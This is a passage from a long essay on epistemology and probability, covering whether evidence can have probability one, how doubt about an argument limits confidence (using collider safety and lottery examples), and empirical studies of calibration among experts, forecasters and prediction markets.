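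Part of the difficulty also comes from how we describe the input. The 0.70 combines what the shopkeeper saw with what he or she expected beforehand. Green and blue started out equally likely and ended at odds of 2.8 to 1, so the glance favored green over blue by a factor of 2.8. It favored green over violet by a factor of about 19. Somebody who expected a different delivery could look by the same candle and apply the same factors to different starting credences. *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2005) uses Jeffrey's method of updating odds to argue that data never turn a probability into a certainty unless they logically exclude every alternative. But a person still has to judge how large the factors are. A second glance by the same candle shouldn't count as much as the first, because any trick of the light would affect both.

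The shopkeeper could avoid Jeffrey's rule by conditionalizing on "the cloth looks green to me by this candle" and calculating the chance that it *is* green from how often green, blue and violet cloths look that way. This treats the report of an appearance as certain, as C. I. Lewis wanted, so Goodman's objection applies. The shopkeeper would also need to have had a credence beforehand that the cloth would look exactly as it did, and hardly anyone has credences that detailed.

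Jeffrey's rule seems to fit regularity better than conditionalization does, since evidence is usually a claim that could have been false. But Easwaran points out that this doesn't support the rule if people become certain of what they learn, since regularity allows credence one in certainties. A defender of the rule needs a separate reason to think that learners shouldn't be certain, such as the chance of misreading a table.

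### Evidence as what a person knows

Timothy Williamson accepts that much empirical evidence has probability one. He holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. The probability of a claim on her evidence is its initial probability (how plausible it was before any evidence) conditional on all of that knowledge. Anything she knows therefore has probability one, because she is conditioning on it.

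He avoids the problem of credences that never change by always starting again from the initial probabilities. Suppose a woman sees one red and one black marble go into an empty bag. She then draws a marble twenty times, replacing it each time, and always gets black. If there is a red marble in the bag, the chance of this is about one in a million. Suppose also that there was initially a one in 10,000 chance that a conjuror would secretly swap the red marble for a second black one.

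If she had conditionalized on "a red marble went in", she would have to put the twenty black draws down to luck, and any further ones too. On Williamson's view, the run of black draws can destroy her knowledge that a red marble went in. Her evidence then includes only that it looked as if one did and that she has drawn black twenty times. If she updates the initial probabilities on this evidence, the odds of a trick are about 105 to 1. Reed describes this as breaking the link between probability one and certainty over time, since a claim that has probability one today can have a lower probability tomorrow.

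The difficulty is deciding when she stops knowing that a red marble went in. As long as she knows this, the probability of a trick is zero, whether she has drawn one black marble or nine. If she stops knowing it after the tenth, the probability goes from zero to about 9% in a single draw. The probabilities don't determine whether this happens at the tenth draw or the fifteenth, because that depends on what it takes to know something.

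On the view that a person's evidence is what she knows, evidence can't include false claims, because nobody can know them. So if the conjuror did palm the red marble, "a red marble went in" never had probability one on the observer's evidence, even though everything would have looked the same to her if the marble had gone in. This view implies that people can be wrong about what their evidence is.

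### Evidence as what is certain

Beddor objects that Williamson's view implies that people who know things hesitantly should be more confident than they need to be. If a person's credence should match the probability on her evidence, and whatever she knows has probability one, then a nervous student who half remembers the right date ought to be completely sure of it. Beddor thinks the student can reasonably have doubts, and concludes that a person's evidence consists of what is epistemically certain for her, which is usually less than what she knows.

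How people talk about evidence gives some support to the view that evidence must be certain. It would be odd to say that the medical evidence settles that smokers get cancer from smoking, and then add that this isn't certain. If evidence is simply knowledge, and people can know things that aren't certain, the remark should sound fine.

Beddor also describes a detective who is asked for evidence against the butler and answers that the cook saw the butler running away with a weapon. If someone points out that the cook has poor eyesight, and the detective takes this seriously, the evidence becomes that the cook *thought* he saw the butler. If the detective also takes seriously that the cook might be lying, the evidence shrinks again, though he has forgotten nothing. What counts as evidence depends on which possibilities are under discussion, just as what counts as "certain" does on Beddor's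 account. On this view C. I. Lewis was right that evidence is certain, but wrong to think that only appearances could qualify.

Williamson could answer that his probabilities measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and that the student may have a good excuse for being less confident. But then the student can no longer use a probability of one to decide how confident to be, which is what most people want a probability for.

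### Certainties that a person can give up

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people confuse being certain with being unwilling to change their minds. On his view, a person is certain of whatever she accepts as settled. She assigns zero probability to its being false and uses it as a premise when she assesses other risks, but she may later have a good reason to stop accepting it. Unger, by contrast, had taken certainty to include the attitude that nothing could count as evidence against the claim. Levi would say that the woman with the bag can be certain that it contains a red marble and also expect that a long enough run of black ones would make her reconsider.

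When she does reconsider, she first withdraws the claim, along with enough of her other beliefs that it no longer follows from the rest. This leaves her with a nonzero probability for the trick, so she can conditionalize on the draws. Easwaran also thinks that giving up a certainty may call for something other than conditionalization, and mentions Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson's 1985 theory of how people withdraw and replace beliefs.

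It isn't obvious why anybody would take the first step of withdrawing the claim, since she is currently certain that it is true. Levi described two kinds of occasion for doing so. She may observe something that contradicts what she has accepted, so that some of it has to go. Or a rival theory may be promising enough that she wants to test it without assuming that it is false. This plausibly describes what sensible people do. But twenty black marbles don't contradict the claim that there is a red one in the bag. They only make it look implausible, so she has to judge for herself when the rival explanation is promising enough to test.

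### Credence one in a context

Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco defend assigning probability one by letting a person's credences depend on her situation. On Clarke's view, for a person to believe something is for her to give it credence one relative to the possibilities she is taking seriously at the time. A man setting off for work believes that his car will start, and plans his morning with no allowance for a breakdown. That evening, when he is deciding whether to buy breakdown insurance, his credence that the car will start tomorrow is below one, though he may have learned nothing about the car since the morning.

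This is a claim about his state of mind, whereas contextualism about "certain" is a claim about a word. Greco defends a related view of evidence. Beddor describes it as a version of C. I. Lewis's picture in which the foundations have to be undoubted but don't have to be impossible to doubt.

Beddor thinks Clarke's account fits psychological certainty better than belief. People often say things like "I believe the butler did it, but I'm not certain," and they don't seem to be describing a credence of one. Clarke's account works well for things a person takes completely for granted, such as the statistician's assumption that every bottle in the trial carried the right label.

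Beddor shows how to derive a credence of one in a context from an ordinary credence below one. We start with probabilities that allow for every possibility, then conditionalize on the assumption that none of the ignored possibilities is true. For example, a woman who is 99.9999% sure that Marseille is in France becomes 100% sure when she ignores the possibility of a hoax about French geography. A Bayesian can say that the first number is her real credence and the second a convenient rounding. Someone who agrees with Clarke can reply that the woman has no permanent list of everything that might go wrong, and so no single underlying credence. The disagreement over whether she really has credence one depends partly on whether such a list exists.

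### A penny against torture

Williamson used a bet to argue that people who think of probability as degree of belief should hardly ever give an empirical claim probability one. Suppose somebody offers you a penny on the condition that they will torture you if Marseille turns out not to be in France. If your probability that Marseille is in France is one, the offer is a free penny. Most people would refuse it, which suggests that their probability is lower. Mark Kaplan used a similar bet against Williamson's own theory, on which whatever we know has probability one. If the theory is right, it seems that we should stake our lives for a penny on anything we know.

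Easwaran replies that the torture case seems to rule out near-certainty as well as certainty. If you think being tortured would be as bad as losing a billion dollars, or 100 billion pennies, then the penny is worth the risk whenever your chance of being wrong is below about one in 100 billion. So refusing the bet seems to rule out even a credence of 99.9999999999%. Easwaran suggests that people are cautious about enormous losses in a way that expected value doesn't capture, and that we should test our intuitions with moderate stakes. It doesn't seem unreasonable for someone with credence one to risk a moderate loss for a penny.

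This weakens the argument but doesn't quite remove it. A person whose credence is just below one can explain her refusal by saying that torture is even worse than she had estimated. If her credence is exactly one, no finite loss can explain the refusal, since any such loss multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. Easwaran's answer to the betting argument for regularity doesn't help either. A person who could lose and can't win may refuse a bet with an expected value of exactly zero, but the penny gives this bet a slightly positive expected value.

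Williamson avoids this by denying that someone who gives a claim probability one has to accept the bet. His reply is consistent, but it gives up the usual connection between a person's probabilities and what she should do.

On a contextual view, hearing the terms of the offer makes anyone stop ignoring the possibility of geographic hoaxes, so the person's credence falls below one and she can refuse. Beddor's *Certainty in Action* discusses an example from Baron Reed that makes this kind of change seem natural. Hugo gets a jellybean for each right answer about Roman history, a painful shock for each wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. He knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC but keeps quiet, explaining that he knew the answer but wasn't absolutely sure.

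A small doubt can affect which choice is best even when little is at stake. In another of Beddor's examples, adapted from Blake Roeber, you can win a keychain by picking true statements on a survey. One question has a choice between "Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*". You know that both are true, but the second is the better choice because it can't possibly be false. The tiny chance of being wrong about Boethius matters because you can avoid it without giving anything up. Beddor concludes that people should take a claim for granted when making a decision only if it is certain, and that knowing it isn't always enough.

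Most decisions aren't like the torture bet, though credence one can look suspiciously convenient if it disappears whenever someone is asked to bet on it. A driver who considered every possibility would never set off, and hardly anyone estimates a probability before assuming that the road home is still there.

### Probability one for the failure of homeopathy

C. I. Lewis and Jeffrey would not let the woman give probability one to the claim that homeopathy doesn't work. On Williamson's view, the claim has probability one for her if she knows it. Being careful can't guarantee that she knows it, because if some remedy does work, she never knew that none did, however good her reasons were. Even if she does know it, Williamson's theory doesn't require her to stake her life on it.

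Levi would let a researcher treat the claim that a remedy doesn't work as settled and still revise it later. But while the claim is settled, she has no reason to pay for another trial to find out whether the remedy works, because she is certain that it doesn't. To learn from the trial, she has to withdraw her certainty before she sees the result or be prepared to withdraw it afterwards.

On Beddor's view, as on Clarke's and Greco's, someone can have probability one that a remedy doesn't work while talking over dinner, if nobody there takes seriously the possibility that it does. She no longer has probability one when she sits on a committee deciding whether to fund a trial of the remedy, because the committee has met to discuss that possibility.

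All of these defenders of probability one have trouble with the three trials that seemed to show a homeopathic remedy beating placebo. The reader who started at one chance in a million could calculate that the third trial should take her to 99.9%. Someone who started with probability one that the remedy fails can also change her mind on Williamson's theory or Levi's, but neither theory specifies how many trials it should take. Probability one is therefore reasonable for someone who takes the failure of homeopathy for granted while thinking about something else. When she is considering whether homeopathy works, she needs a probability below one to work out how much a new result should change it.

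## How the chance of a faulty argument limits confidence

A probability below one can still be extremely close to one, especially if it comes from a calculation. By 2010, people on the forum LessWrong had argued about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world, and one of them put the chance at one in 10²⁵. The reasoning was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had caused similar collisions for billions of years without doing harm. One in 10²⁵ is −250 decibels, so this argument would count for as much as eight of the imaginary homeopathy trials.

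But one in 10²⁵ is the chance of a disaster *if the argument is sound*. To get the chance of a disaster, we also have to consider what happens if the argument is unsound:

P(A) = P(A | sound) × P(sound) + P(A | unsound) × P(unsound)

Here A is the disaster. The formula has the same form as the one Reichenbach used against C. I. Lewis. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the argument is sound. The first product is then just under 10⁻²⁵, which is too small to matter. The second is 1% of the *fallback probability*, the chance of a disaster if the argument is unsound, so the fallback probability decides the answer:

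| Fallback probability | Overall chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

An argument that deserves 99% confidence can therefore cut a risk by at most about a hundredfold, even if it puts the risk at 10⁻⁵⁰. That is about 20 decibels of evidence, not the 250 that a figure of 10⁻²⁵ would imply.

If an argument turns out to be faulty, the person should often return to what they would have believed without it. But the flaw can also be evidence against the conclusion. If engineers had hidden a mistake in a safety report, for example, the risk would look higher than if nobody had written a report.

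### How often arguments fail

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used this formula to criticize how scientists estimate the risk of catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe only a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report's argument was flawed.

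Ord and colleagues thought that one in a thousand was, if anything, optimistic. They cited a study of the medical database MEDLINE, which found that journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 articles, and estimated that the rate would have been between 0.1% and 1% if every journal had faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions also miss many flaws. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the current retraction rate at around 0.2%, but estimates that anywhere from 40% to over 80% of unretracted papers are unreliable. A safety report for an expensive machine gets more checking than a typical paper, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they make it hard to assume a rate as low as one in a thousand.

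An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, then a model that includes the asteroid's position and speed and perhaps the pull of other planets, and then a correct calculation. Since a slip in arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the theory is right:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate | theory is adequate) × P(calculation is correct)

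"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory is false but adequate for most asteroids.

All three kinds of failure have happened. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside.

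Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. Ord and colleagues supposed that risk analysts were better at arithmetic than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a rate of one error per thousand simple calculations. They also cited a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

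Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used an AI system to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of them, and potentially substantive ones in 24% to 36%, depending on where the paper appeared. When the researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes, they confirmed 263.

A paper with a mistake may still have a true conclusion. Many of these mistakes were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation, and even some of the "substantive" ones would only confuse a reader. The formula uses the chance that the argument fails to support its conclusion. That chance is lower than the chance that the paper contains an error, and nobody has measured it well.

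### The case of the colliders

Physicists had argued carefully that particle accelerators were safe, sometimes giving very small probabilities of disaster. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, produce a clump of "strange matter" that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outward at the speed of light. Physicists usually replied with the cosmic-ray argument.

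An analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, put the chance of producing dangerous strange matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues pointed out that if each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

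In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Even if natural collisions often destroyed planets, everyone able to ask the question would live on a planet that had survived. By then the collider had been running for five years. After correcting the argument, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

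This episode supports both sides. Experts had unknowingly relied on an unsound argument about the planet's survival, but when somebody repaired it, the conclusion still held and the estimated risk was even lower.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the fallback probability, the chance of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. Since destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the fallback probability must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose also that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the safety report's has a serious flaw. The fallback probability must then be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the report shouldn't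 be taken to settle whether the collider is safe.

It seems reasonable to me that most flaws in a safety argument would leave the Earth intact, as the one in 2005 did. A commenter in the LessWrong debate pointed out that the theory that says a collider might make tiny black holes also says they would evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong, the main reason to expect any black holes disappears too. Someone who puts the chance of disaster, if the argument is flawed, at one in a million gets an overall chance of one in 10 billion, and less than one expected death. The formula doesn't settle who is right about the one-in-a-million figure, and Ord and colleagues admitted that this was the hardest part to estimate.

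Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* (2008) reported an argument at an Oxford conference between Ord and Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had worked on the collider's safety. Mangano objected that he could use the same one-in-1,000 figure for anything at all. Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that might end humanity. A correction to the article gave Ord's own estimate of the chance of disaster as between one in 10,000 and one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

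The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 10³⁴, but both could be reasonable. Mangano's makes sense as the chance of a disaster if physicists understand the relevant physics, while Ord's includes the chance that they don't. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but this doesn't help in choosing between the estimates, because both made that outcome very likely.

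Mangano was right that the formula applies to everything. For most questions it makes no practical difference. A one in a million chance of a house fire, for example, isn't worth a second report. The formula does seem to raise a problem for trivial acts, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

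The formula also applies to their own paper. They supposed, very pessimistically, that there was a 90% chance that their method was wrong, in which case readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that it was right would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Another worry is that repeated doubts about one's own estimates would push confidence in any belief toward zero. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim, but only 90% sure of that estimate, might think she should be 81% sure, then 73%, and so on. Like C. I. Lewis's endless chain, this calculation leaves out the chance that the claim is true even though the estimate is wrong. Each further reduction would also need a new reason for doubt, and usually the reason is one she has already counted.

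### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The same reasoning applies to everyday predictions. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He argued that someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because more than one time in a billion a modeler gets completely confused, a programmer writes a disastrous bug, or someone at the website accidentally swaps the two candidates' chances.

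He called the model's figure the internal level of confidence. The external level is the confidence a person should have after allowing for such mistakes. If the model has a 1% chance of being broken, and the incumbent would have an even chance without it, the external level is about 99.5%. If incumbents win 90% of the time, it is about 99.9%. Thompson makes a similar distinction for scientific models in *Escape from model land*, and warns against mistaking "model-land quantities" for quantities in the real world.

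The less we trust the model, the closer to even odds we should stay, because the model is our only reason for moving from even odds to a billion to one. This holds even if a faulty model is as likely to be too cautious as too confident. Alexander gives the example of an insane person who reports that an angel gave the incumbent the same billion-to-one odds. Nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that it might just as well be too low.

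Alexander's most extreme example came from a creationist, who had calculated that the parts of a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together at random, and concluded that the odds were 10^4,478,296 to one (about 45 million decibels) that God had created it. Alexander called this "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been". He thought the arithmetic was probably correct. The mistake was to treat the chance of a cell assembling in one particular random way as the chance that life could arise without God. Even someone with good reason to be 99% sure that the calculation settled the question could have used it to raise the odds by only about a hundredfold.

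A small change in an assumption can have almost as large an effect. Suppose 100 million people vote independently, each with the same known probability of choosing the first candidate. If that probability is exactly 50%, the chance of a tie is a little under one in 10,000. If it is 49.9%, the chance is less than 10⁻⁹⁰. Before an election nobody knows voters' leanings to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the second figure is the chance of a tie in the model, not a sound estimate of the chance in a real election.

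### Why a lottery ticket is different

If a lottery has a billion tickets and Bob holds one, it seems right to give him one chance in a billion of winning, even though the argument for this could be flawed. Alexander explained that a flaw would give us no reason to favor Bob. Somebody may have rigged the draw, for example, but they are no more likely to have rigged it for him than for anyone else. So the fallback probability is also one in a billion, and the formula gives the same answer however much we doubt the argument.

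This exception covers mistakes about *which* ticket will win, but not mistakes about how many will. Alexander noted that the organizers might, out of kindness, declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot. If the chance of that is more than one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of "winning". A commenter added that you might have misheard "million" as "billion". If there is a 1% chance of this, Bob's chance is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 91 million, which is about eleven times the original figure.

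A general rule against ever assigning a probability below, say, one in a million fails for lotteries. A one-dollar ticket with one chance in 100 million of winning $20 million is worth about 20 cents on average, but someone who followed the rule would value it at $20. The rule can also break the laws of probability, because more than a million mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a probability of one in a million.

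### Whether doubt needs reasons too

Earlier in 2010, *Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong essay by komponisto, had argued that people on the forum were so afraid of overconfidence that they overcorrected. It criticized, for example, Yudkowsky's remark that he couldn't make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

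According to komponisto, a probability measures how much evidence a person has, not how sure she feels or how soon she would tire of making predictions. The chance that her model of the world is wrong must also be estimated from evidence, so anyone who raises a calculated probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ to one in a million needs a better reason than "a vague sense of uneasiness".

The usual reason people give for limiting confidence is that scientists have been wrong before. In response, komponisto's essay argued that we can often see why they were wrong. Kelvin's mistake is a good reason to distrust calculations about the Earth's temperature that ignore radioactivity, but a much weaker reason to distrust a physicist who knows what Kelvin left out. When a prediction fails, komponisto wrote, we should find the fault and fix it, as a programmer debugs code, instead of promising to be more modest. *You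 Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a 2025 essay mainly about how AI should change people's ambitions, repeats the advice.

Alexander replied, in the comments under his own essay, that a modern physicist who has learned from Kelvin should be grouped with earlier scientists who also learned from their predecessors and planned to do better. Kelvin may have been one of them. Alexander suggested checking whether the best physicists of 1950 made more successful predictions over the next fifty years than the best of 1850 did. Fixing known mistakes should improve scientists' record, but Kelvin could not have known to check for radioactivity. Past failures therefore still give some evidence about how many undiscovered mistakes remain.

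A second argument in the essay was that giving too much weight to absurd hypotheses is a greater danger than overconfidence. In the discussion, komponisto gave the example of a marble statue waving. The molecules in its arm jiggle at random, and the arm would move if they all happened to move the same way at once. Physicists can calculate the probability, which is extremely small, and it seems silly to raise it to 1% just because people who claim to be sure are often wrong.

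One reply is that if you saw a marble statue wave, you should suspect an elaborate prank in which someone sawed off the arm and replaced it while you were distracted. Such a prank might deserve a probability of one in a million beforehand, but the molecules all moving together by chance still wouldn't. I think this is the right way to combine the two views. Because a prank could make a statue appear to wave, the physics can't push the probability of seeing that anywhere near the figure calculated for the molecules. Only a mistake in the physics could make it likelier that the molecules will all move together by chance, and few such mistakes would.

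Alexander and komponisto disagreed less than it seemed. When Alexander's essay came out, komponisto accepted that almost nobody would believe a billion-to-one forecast of an election. He objected mainly to people who called one in 10 billion too low a probability for the existence of God only because humans tend to be overconfident. Alexander allowed that some claims could deserve probabilities around 10⁻²⁰. He was right that one argument can't justify more confidence than we have in the argument itself, unless the probability we would assign if the argument failed is extreme too. But komponisto was right that this second probability needs evidence as much as anything else does, and that the possibility of a faulty argument doesn't provide any.

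Philosophers had a similar dispute more recently over the "time of perils", the hypothesis that humanity faces a high risk of extinction now but will be very safe for a very long time if it survives the next few centuries. If this is true, reducing the risk now could be enormously valuable. Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that someone who is 99% confident in a model on which the stakes are low should still treat them as high, because a 1% chance that they are extremely high is enough to make them high on average.

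Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replied that a claim shouldn't get a probability of 1% just because it is possible. He invented the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, and said he might well give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such stories must have very low probabilities because they are mutually exclusive. Yetter-Chappell answered that he had used 1% only as an illustration, and that the time of perils was far more credible than the time of carols.

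Thorstad is right that the 1% needs an argument. But his point about incompatible stories doesn't by itself justify a probability anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would take around 10¹⁰⁰ rival stories, all about equally plausible. A million rivals would only bring the average probability down to one in a million. A very low figure also needs an argument, and that argument could be flawed too.

### Several arguments for one conclusion

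The limit on confidence applies to each argument separately, so people can exceed it by finding more arguments. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. Together they can cut a risk by a factor of up to 10,000.

Ord and colleagues credited a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, with combining three arguments that would all have to fail for the overall argument to fail. The simple cosmic-ray argument had a gap, because black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might stay. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any black hole made at the collider would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, it would probably keep its electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic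 rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

When a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, doubts about the steps accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows this for structured arguments that an AI system is safe. One can multiply the confidence in each step, or add up the doubts and subtract them from 100%. In the paper's example, multiplying leaves a little confidence in the conclusion and adding leaves none. With either method, 95% confidence in a conclusion that depends on 30 equally doubtful steps requires about 99.8% confidence in each step.

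Two arguments are rarely as independent as they look, since the people who make them have often read the same textbooks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because they missed partly different errors. All seven errors that every reviewer missed involved information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. Adding more reviewers of the same sort might not have found them, just as a second team checking the arithmetic for Castle Bravo would not have noticed the missing lithium reaction. Arguments that rely on different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. In the case of homeopathy, for example, one argument relies on the chemistry of extreme dilutions and another on the results of clinical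 trials.

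## How often people are right when they are sure

It is hard to tell whether an argument contains a flaw that nobody has noticed, but we can count how often confident people are wrong. People are well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. If so, about one in 10,000 claims they hold with 99.99% confidence should be false, and no claim they hold with 100% confidence should be.

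Checking whether someone is well calibrated near 100% takes a very large number of claims. Suppose a woman is right 99.99% of the time. In 10,000 claims she has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, a 37% chance of making one and a 26% chance of making more, so none of these results would be surprising. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, she would need to make about 30,000 claims without a mistake. A perfect record on 100 claims favors 99.99% accuracy over 99% by a factor of only 2.7, because someone who is right 99% of the time still has a 37% chance of getting them all right.

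Overconfidence is much easier to detect. Someone who is right 99.99% of the time has about one chance in 20,000 of making two or more mistakes in a hundred claims, so two mistakes cast serious doubt on a claim to that accuracy. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls overall calibration a minimal "sanity check" for this reason. Failing it shows that a forecaster is doing something wrong, but passing it doesn't rule out other mistakes.

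Following Bayes's rule doesn't guarantee calibration. A Bayesian who forecasts rain every day gives probability one to her forecasts' being calibrated in the long run. But suppose it stays dry whenever she puts the chance of rain at 50% or more, and rains whenever she puts it lower. Her forecasts would be badly calibrated, though she had given such a run of weather probability zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proved that for any method of forecasting, the sequences of events on which it fails to be calibrated are typical in a topological sense, and those on which it succeeds are rare. This doesn't mean that most real forecasters fail, since real events aren't chosen to defeat their forecasts. But a forecaster's certainty that she is calibrated doesn't show that she is, so she still needs to check her forecasts against what happened.

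### The 1977 experiments

The best-known experiments on extreme confidence are in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In one, people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

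Some respondents may have used "100%" loosely. Someone who answers in multiples of ten, for example, will report a credence of 96% as 100%. But this kind of rounding would explain an error rate of at most 5%, not 15% to 30%.

The psychologists also asked for odds, which have no upper limit. They gave people more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, and asked them to pick the more common cause in the United States and give the odds that they were right. People's odds were fairly accurate up to about 3:1. At 100:1 they were right 73% of the time, which justifies odds of slightly less than 3:1. At odds between 10,000:1 and a million to one, they were right 85% to 90% of the time, which justifies odds between 6:1 and 9:1. From 100:1 to a million to one, their confidence rose by 40 decibels, but their accuracy rose by only about 5.

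Because these people may not have understood odds, the psychologists gave another group a twenty-minute lecture on the subject and a chart for converting odds into probabilities. When people in this group gave odds of 1,000:1, they were right about five times out of six.

To find out whether people meant what they said, the psychologists offered bets on every answer rated at 50:1 or better, on terms that would have been fair if those odds had been accurate. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to play, and they would have lost more than $140 in total. The psychologists then offered the game to 19 more people, and 13 accepted. These 13 were wrong on 12% of the answers they had rated at 50:1 or better, while such odds imply 2% or less. Each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the psychologists hadn't waived the debts.

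So people can be sincere about the odds they state and still be wrong far more often than those odds allow. These figures don't show that people are wrong 10% or 20% of the time about everything they are sure of, because the psychologists chose questions whose answers hardly anyone has looked up, such as whether leukemia kills more people than drowning. Participants had to work out their answers from the little they remembered. Few people would do so badly if asked for the capital of France, and on very easy questions people tend to be slightly underconfident.

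Practice with feedback also seems to help. The textbook reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right. It also cites 1987 research by David Ronis and Frank Yates, who found that general-knowledge questions produce relatively strong overconfidence.

### Forecasters and markets near 0% and 100%

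The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 27% of the events the experts called sure things didn't happen, and about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues complained that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did. But being wrong about a quarter of sure things is a poor record, however well the experts did on other questions.

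Amateurs who forecast regularly can do better, at least when they think an event is unlikely. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that the forecasting website's users were well calibrated at low probabilities but too confident at high ones. The analysis suggests a version of Murphy's law as an explanation, since people easily overlook some of the many ways a likely event can fail to happen. If that is right, a 99% forecast that something will happen is usually less reliable than a 99% forecast that it won't.

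Good forecasters can also be too cautious. The Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped to lead, competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies. According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, the team won each year by being the fastest to find ways of pushing its probabilities toward 0 for things that didn't happen and toward 1 for things that did. One way was to combine many people's forecasts with algorithms. If several forecasters are each 80% sure for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify being much more than 80% sure.

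Prediction markets provide far more data. On these exchanges, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 95 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 95%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges. Contracts bought for 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied, and those bought for less than 10 cents paid out 0.23 percentage points less often. Both errors show too little confidence, whereas the 1977 experiments found too much. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found a similar pattern in over 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, another large exchange.

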